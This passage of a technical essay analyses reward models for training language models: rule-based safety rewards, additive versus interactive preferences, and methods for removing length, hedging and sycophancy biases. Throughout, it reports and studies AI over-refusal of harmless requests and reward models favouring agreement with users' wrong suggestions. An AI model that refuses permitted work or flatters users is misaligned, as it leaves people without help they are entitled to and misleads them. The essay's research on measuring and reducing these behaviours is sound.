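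To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised a loss that applies a penalty unless the better of two responses has a total reward at least 1 point higher than the other's. This takes minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. They needed human labels for only 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

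The table compares three policies. The first two columns come from a human evaluation. The third gives the share of safe responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real users, and the fourth gives the share of 198 harmless XSTest prompts that the policy answered.

| Training signal | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered | Safe on real unsafe prompts | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
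| Human safety data, corrected | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

Compared with the human safety data, the rules cut wrong refusals from 15.3 to 3.0 per cent but raised unsafe responses to the real prompts from 0.2 to 4.0 per cent. The two policies also differed in their fine-tuning data, so the rules may not account for all of the change. In a cleaner comparison with a smaller policy, adding the rules to the reward model that already included the human safety data cut wrong refusals by 16 percentage points.

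A reward with the interaction written into it still depends on recognising the interaction's parts correctly. The smallest grader judged only 44 per cent of the statements correctly, compared with 94 per cent for the largest, and policies trained with small graders refused more harmless requests. Human labellers agreed with only 85 per cent of the "should comply" labels that were assigned to prompts automatically. When Mu and colleagues raised the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts during policy training, the policy became safer but also refused more harmless requests, even though the reward distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Excessive refusal therefore does not prove that a policy's reward lacks the interaction.

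A judge's instructions can likewise supply the interaction between refusal and request. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses one written rubric for XSTest prompts that should be refused and another for those that should be answered. The first rubric states that refusal is required, so a judge can score well with it by recognising refusals, even if it can't tell when one is appropriate.

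In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained language models that reason before they answer. They used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and chose some of the harmless ones because they sound harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward measures how safe the final answer is. For harmless prompts, it is the average of the scores from a general reward model and a judge that checks for refusals. They also introduced a second reward for harmful prompts, which applies only to the reasoning and encourages the model to consider a harmful reading of the request before arriving at a safe answer.

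Kim and Kumar combine safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests into one score between 0 and 1. Their model scored 0.930, and a version without the reasoning reward scored 0.892. Both versions had separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, so the gain comes from the reasoning reward, not the separation. Because the combined score is a quadratic mean, a model that was perfectly safe only because it refused everything would still score 0.71.

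One of their failed attempts shows a limit of separate rewards. When they applied the reasoning reward to the whole response, including the answer, the model became less helpful on harmless prompts, even though the reward for those prompts had not changed. The same network responds to both kinds of prompt, so training on one kind can change its responses to the other.

The evaluation of Hermes 4, a family of open models designed to refuse less, uses a much simpler conditional reward. For *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that language models typically refuse. An answer earns credit in 29 of the categories. In the other three, which cover harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm, a refusal earns credit instead. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning on and 43.2 with it off, compared with 17.7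 for GPT-4o and 11.3 for GPT-5.

These scores mostly measure willingness to answer. If the categories were equally large, a model that answered every prompt would score about 91 while failing all three inverted categories. Teknium and colleagues used the inverted reward to score finished models, so the results do not show how training on it would affect wrong refusals or safety. The rule also treats every request within a category alike. A question about how to support a suicidal friend and a request for a suicide method would fall in the same category, and a reward model would still have to learn the difference between them.

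## How much of human preference a simple sum explains

A refusal is good for some requests and bad for others, but most qualities of an answer don't reverse in this way. For nearly every request, a true answer is better than a false one and a clear answer is better than a muddled one. If the people who label preference pairs mostly add up such qualities, any model that learns their preferences accurately will look additive, whether or not it has a simplicity bias. Psychologists found evidence that people judge this way decades before the first reward models.

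### Linear models of expert judgment

In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg and others studied clinicians who diagnosed patients from scores on a personality test. The clinicians said they read the scores as a pattern, in which the meaning of one score depended on the others. Yet a weighted sum of the scores reproduced their diagnoses well, and formulas with interaction terms seldom did much better on new cases.

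Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further and dropped the fitted weights. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome, and an "improper" one gets its weights some other way, such as by weighting every cue equally. Dawes presented evidence that even improper models predict numerical outcomes better than expert intuition. In one of his examples, which Harford (2026) retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, the model predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

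A sum with equal weights predicts new cases about as well as one with fitted weights, according to a passage by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Cook (2013) quotes in *Robustness of equal weights*. If sums with quite different weights predict a judgment almost equally well, a good fit by one of them is weak evidence of how the judge reached that judgment.

### When a sum comes close to a product

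Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained in 1974 why linear models do so well. The main condition is that each cue points the same way throughout, so that more of it is never worse, whatever the other cues are. Suppose the worth of an answer is the product of its accuracy and its clarity. Let the two scores be independent, with the same mean μ and variance σ², and write each as μ plus a deviation d. Then

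(μ + d₁)(μ + d₂) = μ² + μ(d₁ + d₂) + d₁d₂.

The middle term is a sum with variance 2μ²σ², and the last term is the interaction, with variance σ⁴. The best additive fit therefore explains a share 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²) of the variance, which depends on the mean and spread of the scores.

| Both scores spread evenly over | Variance that a sum explains |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 98% |
| 0 to 1 | 86% |
| −0.5 to 1 | 40% |
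| −1 to 1 | 0% |

The formula is a pure product in every row. In the first two rows, raising one score never lowers the product, and a sum does nearly as well. In the last two, raising one score lowers the product when the other is negative, and the sum loses most or all of its advantage. A sum fits better when each score always affects the result in the same direction, but this does not guarantee a good fit. For example, a sum explains only two thirds of the variance in an AND of two requirements, and less with more requirements.

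Dawes and Corrigan also pointed out that errors in measuring the cues make the best formula more linear. Suppose a labeller records each of two balanced yes-or-no features correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Each record then has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth. The records can explain 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the variance from each main effect, but only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of the variance from the interaction, which depends on both records. If the judgment is whether both features are present, the main effects' share of the predictable variance rises from 67 to 80 per cent. Noisy features therefore make judgments look more additive than they are, which matters for studies that use a language model to label features.

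### Preferences predicted from judged qualities

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted a sum to 15,000 preference pairs from hh-rlhf, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They used the part about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or more empathetic. Each comparison φᵢ is +1 if the first response has more of the feature, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. The model is

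P(first response preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

with one weight αᵢ per feature and no interaction terms. It predicted 71.3 per cent of new pairs correctly. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, reached about 72 per cent. No single feature moved the predicted probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive.

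This result gives the rival explanation some support, because the preference model should have been much more accurate than a sum with 23 weights if the labels contained large interactions that training could find. But despite their similar accuracy, the two models could in principle disagree on more than half of all pairs, since each has an error rate of about 28 per cent. The sum's accuracy also comes from only 1,000 pairs, so sampling error alone is about 1.4 points, twice the difference between the models.

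A more basic problem is that several of the features are themselves interactions between prompt and response. GPT-4 read the whole conversation before comparing the responses, and it needed the prompt to judge which response was more relevant to the query, which better matched the user's writing style, and, for two other features, which agreed better with the user's stated or implied views. The regression therefore adds up features in which GPT-4 has already combined information from the prompt and the response.

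The result therefore shows that preferences are close to a sum of judged qualities. A reward model could safely ignore context only if preferences were close to a sum of cues such as length and bullet points, which the result doesn't show. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) builds a reward with the same separation between judging and summing. A language model scores each response to a prompt on several features, and logistic regression then fits the weights. The reward is additive in the features, but the scores can still depend on the prompt.

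### Rewards regressed on wanted and unwanted features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied regression to the scores of reward models instead of to human choices. They compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Its developers had trained one on three other datasets, and the second on those datasets plus hh-rlhf, which has 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text as having or lacking 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. The regression is

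r = αᵢ + Σ β_τ t(τ) + error,

where t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise. The constant αᵢ absorbs whatever the prompt alone contributes, so each coefficient β reflects differences between responses to the same prompt.

Training on hh-rlhf raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. These are substantial amounts, since the second reward model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2. In this case, more preference training shifted weight from style to an intended quality.

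A single coefficient per feature cannot show whether the reward model rewards or penalizes that feature in the right contexts. The second reward model also came to reward refusals more, but its coefficient for refusals averages over harmful and harmless requests. With the right mix of requests in the dataset, a reward model that gave every refusal the same bonus could have the same coefficient as one that judged every refusal correctly.

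The second reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26 per cent of pairs, and missed interactions are probably not the main reason. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73 per cent of pairs, so neither a sum nor a product of these two target features can rank the responses in those pairs. Revel and colleagues also checked pairs by hand and often could not tell the responses apart. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice only 34 per cent of the time when both reward models disagreed with that choice, compared with 86 per cent when both agreed with it. Many of the apparent errors may therefore be noise in the human labels, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also be making the same mistakes.

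### Tests that add interaction terms

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combined text and features in one reward model, again on hh-rlhf. They added four features to the internal representation h of the text: response length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. Their reward is

r = wᵀh + φᵀf + ψᵀ(h ⊙ f),

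where f holds the four features and the last term multiplies them with the representation of the text. The best of ten language models improved from an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, and from 72 to 83 per cent of pairs correct.

Oprea and Bâra credit interactions for the 0.10 rise in AUC from adding all four features, because each feature is a weak predictor by itself. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal indicator is positive for 72 to 73 per cent of both. But Oprea and Bâra did not train a version without the interaction term, so the gain could come from the plain sum. Adding each feature alone raised the AUC by 0.03 for length, 0.06 for toxicity, 0.02 for refusal and 0.05 for similarity. These gains total 0.16, more than the 0.10 from all four together, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another. This evidence is also weak, since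 AUC gains need not add up and each single-feature version may include its own interaction with the text.

All four features, including length, come from the prompt and response alone, so the text-only model already had access to this information. Its lower accuracy means that ordinary training did not extract everything useful from the pairs. Simplicity bias could cause this, but so could too little training or the low-rank adapters that Oprea and Bâra used.

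*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions of people's choices with and without interaction terms. Fifty people made 750 choices between two email scenarios, each time picking the one they would rather have AI help them draft. The scenarios varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender and whether the email was routine. Four kinds of model correctly predicted 59.7 per cent of choices on average from these four features, and 59.5 per cent after the researchers added all six pairwise products. The accuracy of logistic regression, which cannot form products by itself, rose only from 58.0 to 58.7 per cent.

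One model, a random forest, nevertheless assigned 61.7 per cent of its "feature importance" to the products. Lai and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the product of effort and urgency carries much of the same information as effort alone. A measure of importance can therefore suggest large interactions even when including them doesn't improve the predictions. The participants, like Goldberg's clinicians, also gave unreliable accounts of their own judgments. They ranked urgency as the most important feature, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) also reports that users' rankings of features predict their preferences poorly.

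The most thorough test is in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026). They collected public verdicts on 2.8 million texts, such as which answers won a prize and which stories readers voted for. They had language models propose criteria that might predict the verdicts, and scored each text on each criterion with a language model or a program. For three tasks, they fitted a series of increasingly flexible models to the same scores. The simplest is a weighted sum. The next replaces each weight with a curve, which allows diminishing returns but not interactions between criteria. The rest are sums of many small decision trees. A tree of depth two uses at most two criteria to score any given text, so it can represent an interaction between two criteria but no more.

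The table gives the AUC on new texts. A bounty is a reward that a user of a question-and-answer site offers for a good answer.

| Model | Maths answers, bounty | Programming answers, bounty | Stories, upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.658 |
| Sum of curves | 0.718 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Trees, up to two criteria | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.655 |
| Trees, up to four criteria | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.643 |
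| Trees, up to six criteria | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.639 |

Pairwise interactions added 0.001 to 0.002, and interactions among three or more criteria added nothing or made the predictions worse. The two bounty tasks each have more than 23,000 answers and between 59 and 85 criteria, so a large interaction would have been hard to miss. The simplicity bias of neural networks trained by gradient descent cannot explain the result, because neither the trees nor the weighted sum is such a network. For judgments like these, a learner that looks additive in the listed criteria may simply be accurate.

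### What a good average fit can hide

Spangher and colleagues selected criteria by how well they predict the verdict, which favours criteria with a main effect. They would probably have dropped a criterion that is good in half the contexts and bad in the other half before testing for interactions. The criteria also came from language models that read the whole text, so the criteria may already contain interactions, as Sharma and colleagues' features do.

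The criteria do miss something in the texts. On story upvotes, a language model trained directly on the text reached an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.665 for a model that had only the criteria. Across twelve tasks, the criteria reproduced the text-trained model's ranking with a median correlation of only 0.56. More flexible ways of combining the criteria did not close this gap, so it does not come from interactions among them. It could come from interactions among finer details of the text, or from single qualities missing from the list. Human readers of the texts with the largest gaps often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. Novelty depends on what other people have already written, so a judge that reads one text at a time cannot assess it.

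Pooling can also hide interactions between the audience and the content. In predicting which posts moderators remove, a criteria-based model fitted to several forums for longer writing had an AUC of 0.606, while one fitted to a single forum about books had an AUC of 0.837. Spangher and colleagues attribute the pattern to differing norms, because what one forum removes is normal in another. This is an XOR-type interaction between forum and content, and a model without the forum's identity as an input can only average over it. The gap may instead arise because some forums are easier to predict. Fitting separate models also does not always help, since in eight other tasks, separate models for each subfield did not close the gap to the text-trained model.

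Preference datasets pool their annotators in the same way. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that interactions between two of the raters' demographic characteristics, such as age and ethnicity, explain 7 to 50 per cent of the variance, depending on the pair and the country. The study still used an additive model, partly because it is easier to interpret and less likely to fit noise. A published model may therefore be additive because that was convenient to fit.

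Rare interactions are the hardest to detect from an average. Suppose an interaction decides 4 per cent of preference pairs and a sum does no better than chance on those. A model that used the full rule would be 2 percentage points more accurate. If annotators choose the better response only three quarters of the time, the gain falls to 1 point, which is less than the sampling error in Sharma and colleagues' test. Bu and colleagues gained about this much when they let the weight on length depend on the question. Such an interaction hardly affects how well a sum fits the dataset, even though the sum does no better than chance on the requests where the interaction matters.

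## What happens when a simple cue is removed from the reward

If a simple cue keeps a reward model from learning better features, removing the cue should make the model's scores more accurate. The size of the improvement depends on when the cue is removed. A finished reward model learns no new features, so removing a cue can only stop that cue from outweighing the features the model already has. Removing the cue during training could do more, because the loss would stay high until the network learned another feature that predicts the labels.

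Pairs whose two responses contain the same amount of the cue provide a test, because the cue can't decide between the responses. Removing the cue after training should leave accuracy on these pairs roughly unchanged, but removing it during training should raise accuracy. For length, the increase should be small, because the longer answer won 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in Singhal and colleagues' datasets. By the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs the longer answer won, a cue that weak lowers the average push towards a perfectly predictive interaction only from 0.5 to between 0.47 and 0.49.

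The way a developer removes the cue also matters. Balancing the data makes length useless on average, but the network can still learn that length helps with some questions and hurts with others. Deleting the information about length prevents the network from learning any interaction that involves length.

### Subtracting a direction from a finished reward model

The method in *One Bias After Another* changes the last hidden state h, the list of numbers that a reward model's final layer turns into a score. The researchers collect responses with and without a cue, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference of means is a direction p. They then replace h with

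h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything that lies along p. To remove several cues at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, full removal changes the score from w·h to w·h − (w·p)(p·h). A developer could get the same result by changing the final layer's weights, so the method cannot create a feature that the network had not already computed.

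To test length, the researchers had a small language model write a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of a set of school maths problems. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

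| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8% | 83.7 → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9% | 67.5 → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9 → 84.5% | 71.0 → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2 → 81.9% | 56.2 → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2 → 75.3% | 67.7 → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, has the familiar bias towards long solutions. Once the researchers removed it, the model did no better than chance, so it had no other way to recognise a correct solution. The four newer models are biased towards short solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the expanded solutions may also have been worse, since a small model padded them. Removing the bias raised the four models' accuracy on verbose solutions by 2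 to 19 points and changed their accuracy on concise ones by less than a point. This fits the prediction that removing a bias from a finished reward model does not give it any new ability to recognise correct solutions.

A second test gave a similar result. Each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to each new problem, and removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. All of that gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, but their scores on these solutions had hardly varied with length even before the removal.

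### Other corrections to finished models

RM-Bench allows a stricter comparison, because its normal split pairs right and wrong answers in the same style. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested three corrections on it in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for every character. The second uses regression to estimate how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate. The third, their own, finds the neurons whose activity most closely follows one of five cues, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and holds those neurons at their median values. It changes fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons.

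| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 7B | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| | Neurons held at medians | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| GRM, 2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| | Neurons held at medians | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |

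The regression reversed FsfairX's preference. The model became much better at rejecting elaborate wrong answers and much worse at accepting elaborate right ones, and its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent. No correction raised accuracy on the normal split by more than 1.4 points. Shinoda and colleagues' own method avoided the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, as they claim, but it changed every figure by less than 2 points, so it may have left most of the bias in place.

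### Hedging, where removal uncovers a dependence on context

*One Bias After Another* also tests how reward models treat expressions of doubt, by comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think…". When only the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. Removing the hedging direction reduced the drop to between −4 and 2 points.

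A reward model should penalize hedging less when the answer is doubtful. To test this, the researchers sorted questions by whether the model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, then checked whether it preferred the direct or the hedged version of the correct answer. Before the cue was removed, the newer models almost always preferred the direct version. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama did so for 99.7 per cent of the questions it had got right and 98.6 per cent of those it had got wrong. After removal, the figures were 65.4 and 33.7 per cent. In all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, the model preferred the direct version more than half the time on questions it had got right. On questions it had got wrong, it preferred the direct version less than half the time in 18 of the 20 combinations.

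The value of a hedge here depends on the question, which is an interaction that a large main effect had hidden. The reward model had already learned this interaction, because subtracting a direction does not train the network. The way the researchers sorted the questions also accounts for some of the gap. A model is more likely to count as right on a question if it happens to give the direct correct answer a high score, and that score also makes the direct version more likely to beat the hedged one. Random variation in the scores would therefore produce a gap even if a hedge had the same value on every question.

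Removing position bias worked less consistently. The researchers moved the correct option among four places in a list and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, removing the bias cut the standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 7.8 to 6.4 for the larger Skywork-Qwen, and Skywork-Llama did not improve. None of the removals raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which stayed between 69 and 70 per cent.

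### Agreement and model style

The method worked poorly on two biases. The first is agreement with the user. The researchers added a suggested answer to questions where the reward model had picked the right answer without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the model switched to it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the agreement direction often reduced this rate, but it also made the models less likely to switch to a correct suggestion on questions they had got wrong. On one group of tasks, the larger Skywork-Qwen's rate of switching to wrong suggestions fell from 37 to 16 per cent, while its rate of switching to correct ones fell from 57 to 17 per cent.

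The second is sensitivity to model style. The researchers measured how much more likely a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 for one pair of reward model and language model.

*One Bias After Another* calls such biases "high-complexity", entangled and dependent on context. Resistance to a linear fix does not prove that they are interactions. A main effect can resist because the network stores it along several directions. In the smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still tell long solutions from short ones with an AUC of 0.77 after one direction was removed. A reward that favours medium length involves only one feature, but it would also resist because no straight line captures it. A cue can also share a direction with a useful feature,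 so that removing the cue damages that feature.

The results on agreement are close to what a plain main effect would produce. Suppose a reward model estimates which answer is right and adds a fixed bonus for agreeing with the user. The bonus does harm when the model can already tell which answer is right and helps when it can't, so lowering the bonus reduces both harmful and helpful agreement. To do better, the model would have to give the user's opinion more weight when it is unsure of the answer. The ideal reward therefore contains an interaction between the user's opinion and the model's uncertainty, but the trade-off is not evidence that the flawed reward does.

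For style, part of the evidence is how well a linear classifier separates the two classes before and after one direction is removed. The AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. For position, which the researchers count as simple, it fell from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54. These ranges overlap too much to support a sharp division into two kinds of bias. A successful linear fix also doesn't show that a bias is simple, because a pretrained network may represent a product of two features as a single direction, and removing that direction would remove an interaction.

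One measurement that bears on interactions is how well a linear classifier could tell agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one in the last hidden state. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across five models. A linear final layer can penalise agreement with wrong claims and reward agreement with right ones only if the hidden state distinguishes them. The larger Skywork-Qwen had the highest AUC and gave in to wrong suggestions least often, while DeBERTa had the lowest AUC and gave in most often. This is suggestive at best, since there were only five models and three came from one family.

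### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues removed the reward for length while training a policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against Skywork-Llama, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on short factual questions (TriviaQA), where the policy also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

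| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without the penalty, the policy's accuracy and confidence stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change. The effect is clear only at λ = 8, and even there the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Tests of sycophancy showed no consistent change.

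Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", in which pressure moves from the penalised cue to a correlated one. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so the penalty and the reward model both push towards confident wording. This explanation fits the reward model they used, whose accuracy fell by 27 points in *One Bias After Another* when the correct answer contained a hedge. It explains the loss of accuracy less well, since that loss was much larger than the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, and they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

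This experiment is also a limited test of the causal claim because the reward model stayed frozen and could not learn anything in place of length. The penalty is itself a main effect, since it lowers the reward by the same amount per token whether or not the question needs a long answer.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the difference

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot always distinguish a successful removal from one that shifts the bias to another cue or does more harm than good. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test set but different starting policies, and the trained policies have different outcomes. The best policy depends on the starting policy, which the test set contains no information about.

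Suppose a reward model gives long answers a bonus of β ln 3, which triples their odds, and a developer removes it. Two starting policies each write long answers half the time and confident answers half the time. In the first, length and confidence are independent. In the second, 80 per cent of short answers are confident but only 20 per cent of long ones are. After training with the bonus, the first policy is confident in 50 per cent of its answers and the second in 35 per cent. After training without it, both are confident in 50 per cent, so removing the bonus raises the share of confident answers by 15 points in the second policy and doesn't change it in the first.

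The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Fixed tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection worked, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. They also prove that researchers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing policies trained with and without the correction, if they measure the true reward and every other unwanted cue. In practice, this comparison can rule out a shift only to the cues that researchers thought to measure.

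By this standard, none of the 30 published methods they surveyed has been shown to remove a bias cleanly. Five made the policy or its selected answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve, including the borrowed responses in *RRM* and Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent weight on length, improved the policy, but the researchers did not track enough other cues. For the remaining thirteen, the published results do not isolate the effect on a policy. The missing measurements do not show that these methods failed, and researchers had not set themselves this standard.

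Two of the five failures come from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests, in which reward models chose the best of 64 answers. With the direction-removal method, the chosen answers improved for four reward models but not for AllenAI-Llama, whose new choices won only 46.2 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with its old ones. The regression method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Only the same-prompt correlation matters when a reward model chooses an answer, because it chooses among answers to one prompt. One correction for all prompts cannot fix a dependence on length that varies from prompt to prompt.

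### Removal during training

Ye and colleagues apply the pressure while the reward model is still learning. Their method, PRISM, measures several cues φⱼ in every response, such as length, the variety of words and a GPT-4o rating of sycophancy. It changes the Bradley-Terry loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, φⱼ)².

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar cues and close to 0 when the cues differ. The first change therefore requires the preferred response to lead by a larger reward margin when the cues are too similar to separate the two. The second change penalises any correlation between the reward and a cue within a batch of training examples.

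The first change is small because neither λ exceeds 0.1 during training. For two responses with equal scores, the push rises from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The penalty on correlations targets main effects, so it would not affect a reward that favours length for half the questions and brevity for the other half, because the two would cancel. In principle, a reward model trained with PRISM can therefore still learn the interaction. PRISM's list of cues also includes ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which a reward model arguably should reward.

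PRISM averaged 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 per cent for an ordinary reward model built on the same base network by the project that assembled PRISM's training data. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 86.4 to 93.1 per cent, and the score on difficult chat questions rose from 65.1 to 68.3. We would expect higher scores if the causal claim is right, but GRM, a method that regularises the network's hidden states, reached 87.0 per cent with the same base network, so much of the gain may come from regularisation in general.

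On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 90.6 per cent on easy pairs, 76.3 on normal ones and 46.9 on hard ones, so an elaborate style still decided many of its choices. Yet Ye and colleagues report that the scores it gave responses on the same benchmark had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The reward model may have relied on Markdown formatting, which those three measures do not directly capture. The correlation may also have disappeared only in the pooled data, as it did with the regression method.

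### Whether the interaction appears once the cue is gone

None of these studies shows a reward model learning an interaction because a cue was removed. Corrections applied after training cannot show this, and the hedging result reveals a dependence on context that the model already had. PRISM and DynaCF both acted during training, but their gains are averages over benchmarks that do not isolate interactions.

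The missing test could follow Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on slabs with and without the simpler linear feature. Researchers could take Pitis and colleagues' pairs, in which the context reverses the preference, and add a stock phrase to one response in each pair. The phrase would accompany the preferred response 95 per cent of the time in one training set and 50 per cent of the time in the other. Both sets would contain the same evidence for the interaction. If only the reward model trained on the 50 per cent set followed the context on new pairs without the phrase, the cue would have prevented the other model from learning the interaction.

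## Larger reward models and more preference data

Correcting a reward model cue by cue requires someone to notice each cue and then correct for it separately. Scale might be a more general remedy. A larger pretrained network represents more combinations of features before reward training begins, and a larger dataset contains more pairs in which a shortcut fails. Kasetty and colleagues describe learning as compression, which also implies that enough data will favour the complex rule, because the simple rule's errors keep adding up.

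"Scale" can refer to several changes. A developer can use a larger network, collect more preference pairs, raise the share of pairs that contradict a cue, or replace the reward model with a judge that reasons in writing before it gives a score. Developers often make two or three of these changes at once in the models they publish, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

### More exceptions, the same share

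Suppose the longer response is chosen in 98 per cent of pairs, and the other 2 per cent are exceptions that depend on the question. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 2,000 exceptions, and one of 10 million contains 200,000. But training minimises an average over all pairs, and exceptions are 2 per cent of the pairs in both datasets. The table compares these two datasets with a small one in which a fifth of the pairs are exceptions. The last column gives the average push towards the interaction once the network has learned the length cue, calculated as 2p(1 − p).

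| Pairs | Exceptions | Exceptions in a batch of 256 | Batches in one pass | Push towards the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 5 | 391 | 0.04 |
| 10,000,000 | 200,000 (2%) | 5 | 39,063 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 51 | 391 | 0.32 |

The larger dataset leaves the push as weak as before but applies it in 100 times as many updates. It also makes memorisation harder, because a network can fit 2,000 exceptions one by one over several passes, as Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models seem to have done, but cannot do this with 200,000 exceptions that it sees once each. Raising the share of exceptions to 20 per cent makes the push eight times stronger, with a tenth as many exceptions as the larger dataset.

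Although the exceptions are rare, they cause about 80 per cent of the remaining loss for a scorer that relies on length alone. Such a scorer does best by giving the longer response a probability of 0.98, which makes its loss 0.02 on an ordinary pair and 3.91 on an exception. Learning the full rule would therefore still lower the loss.

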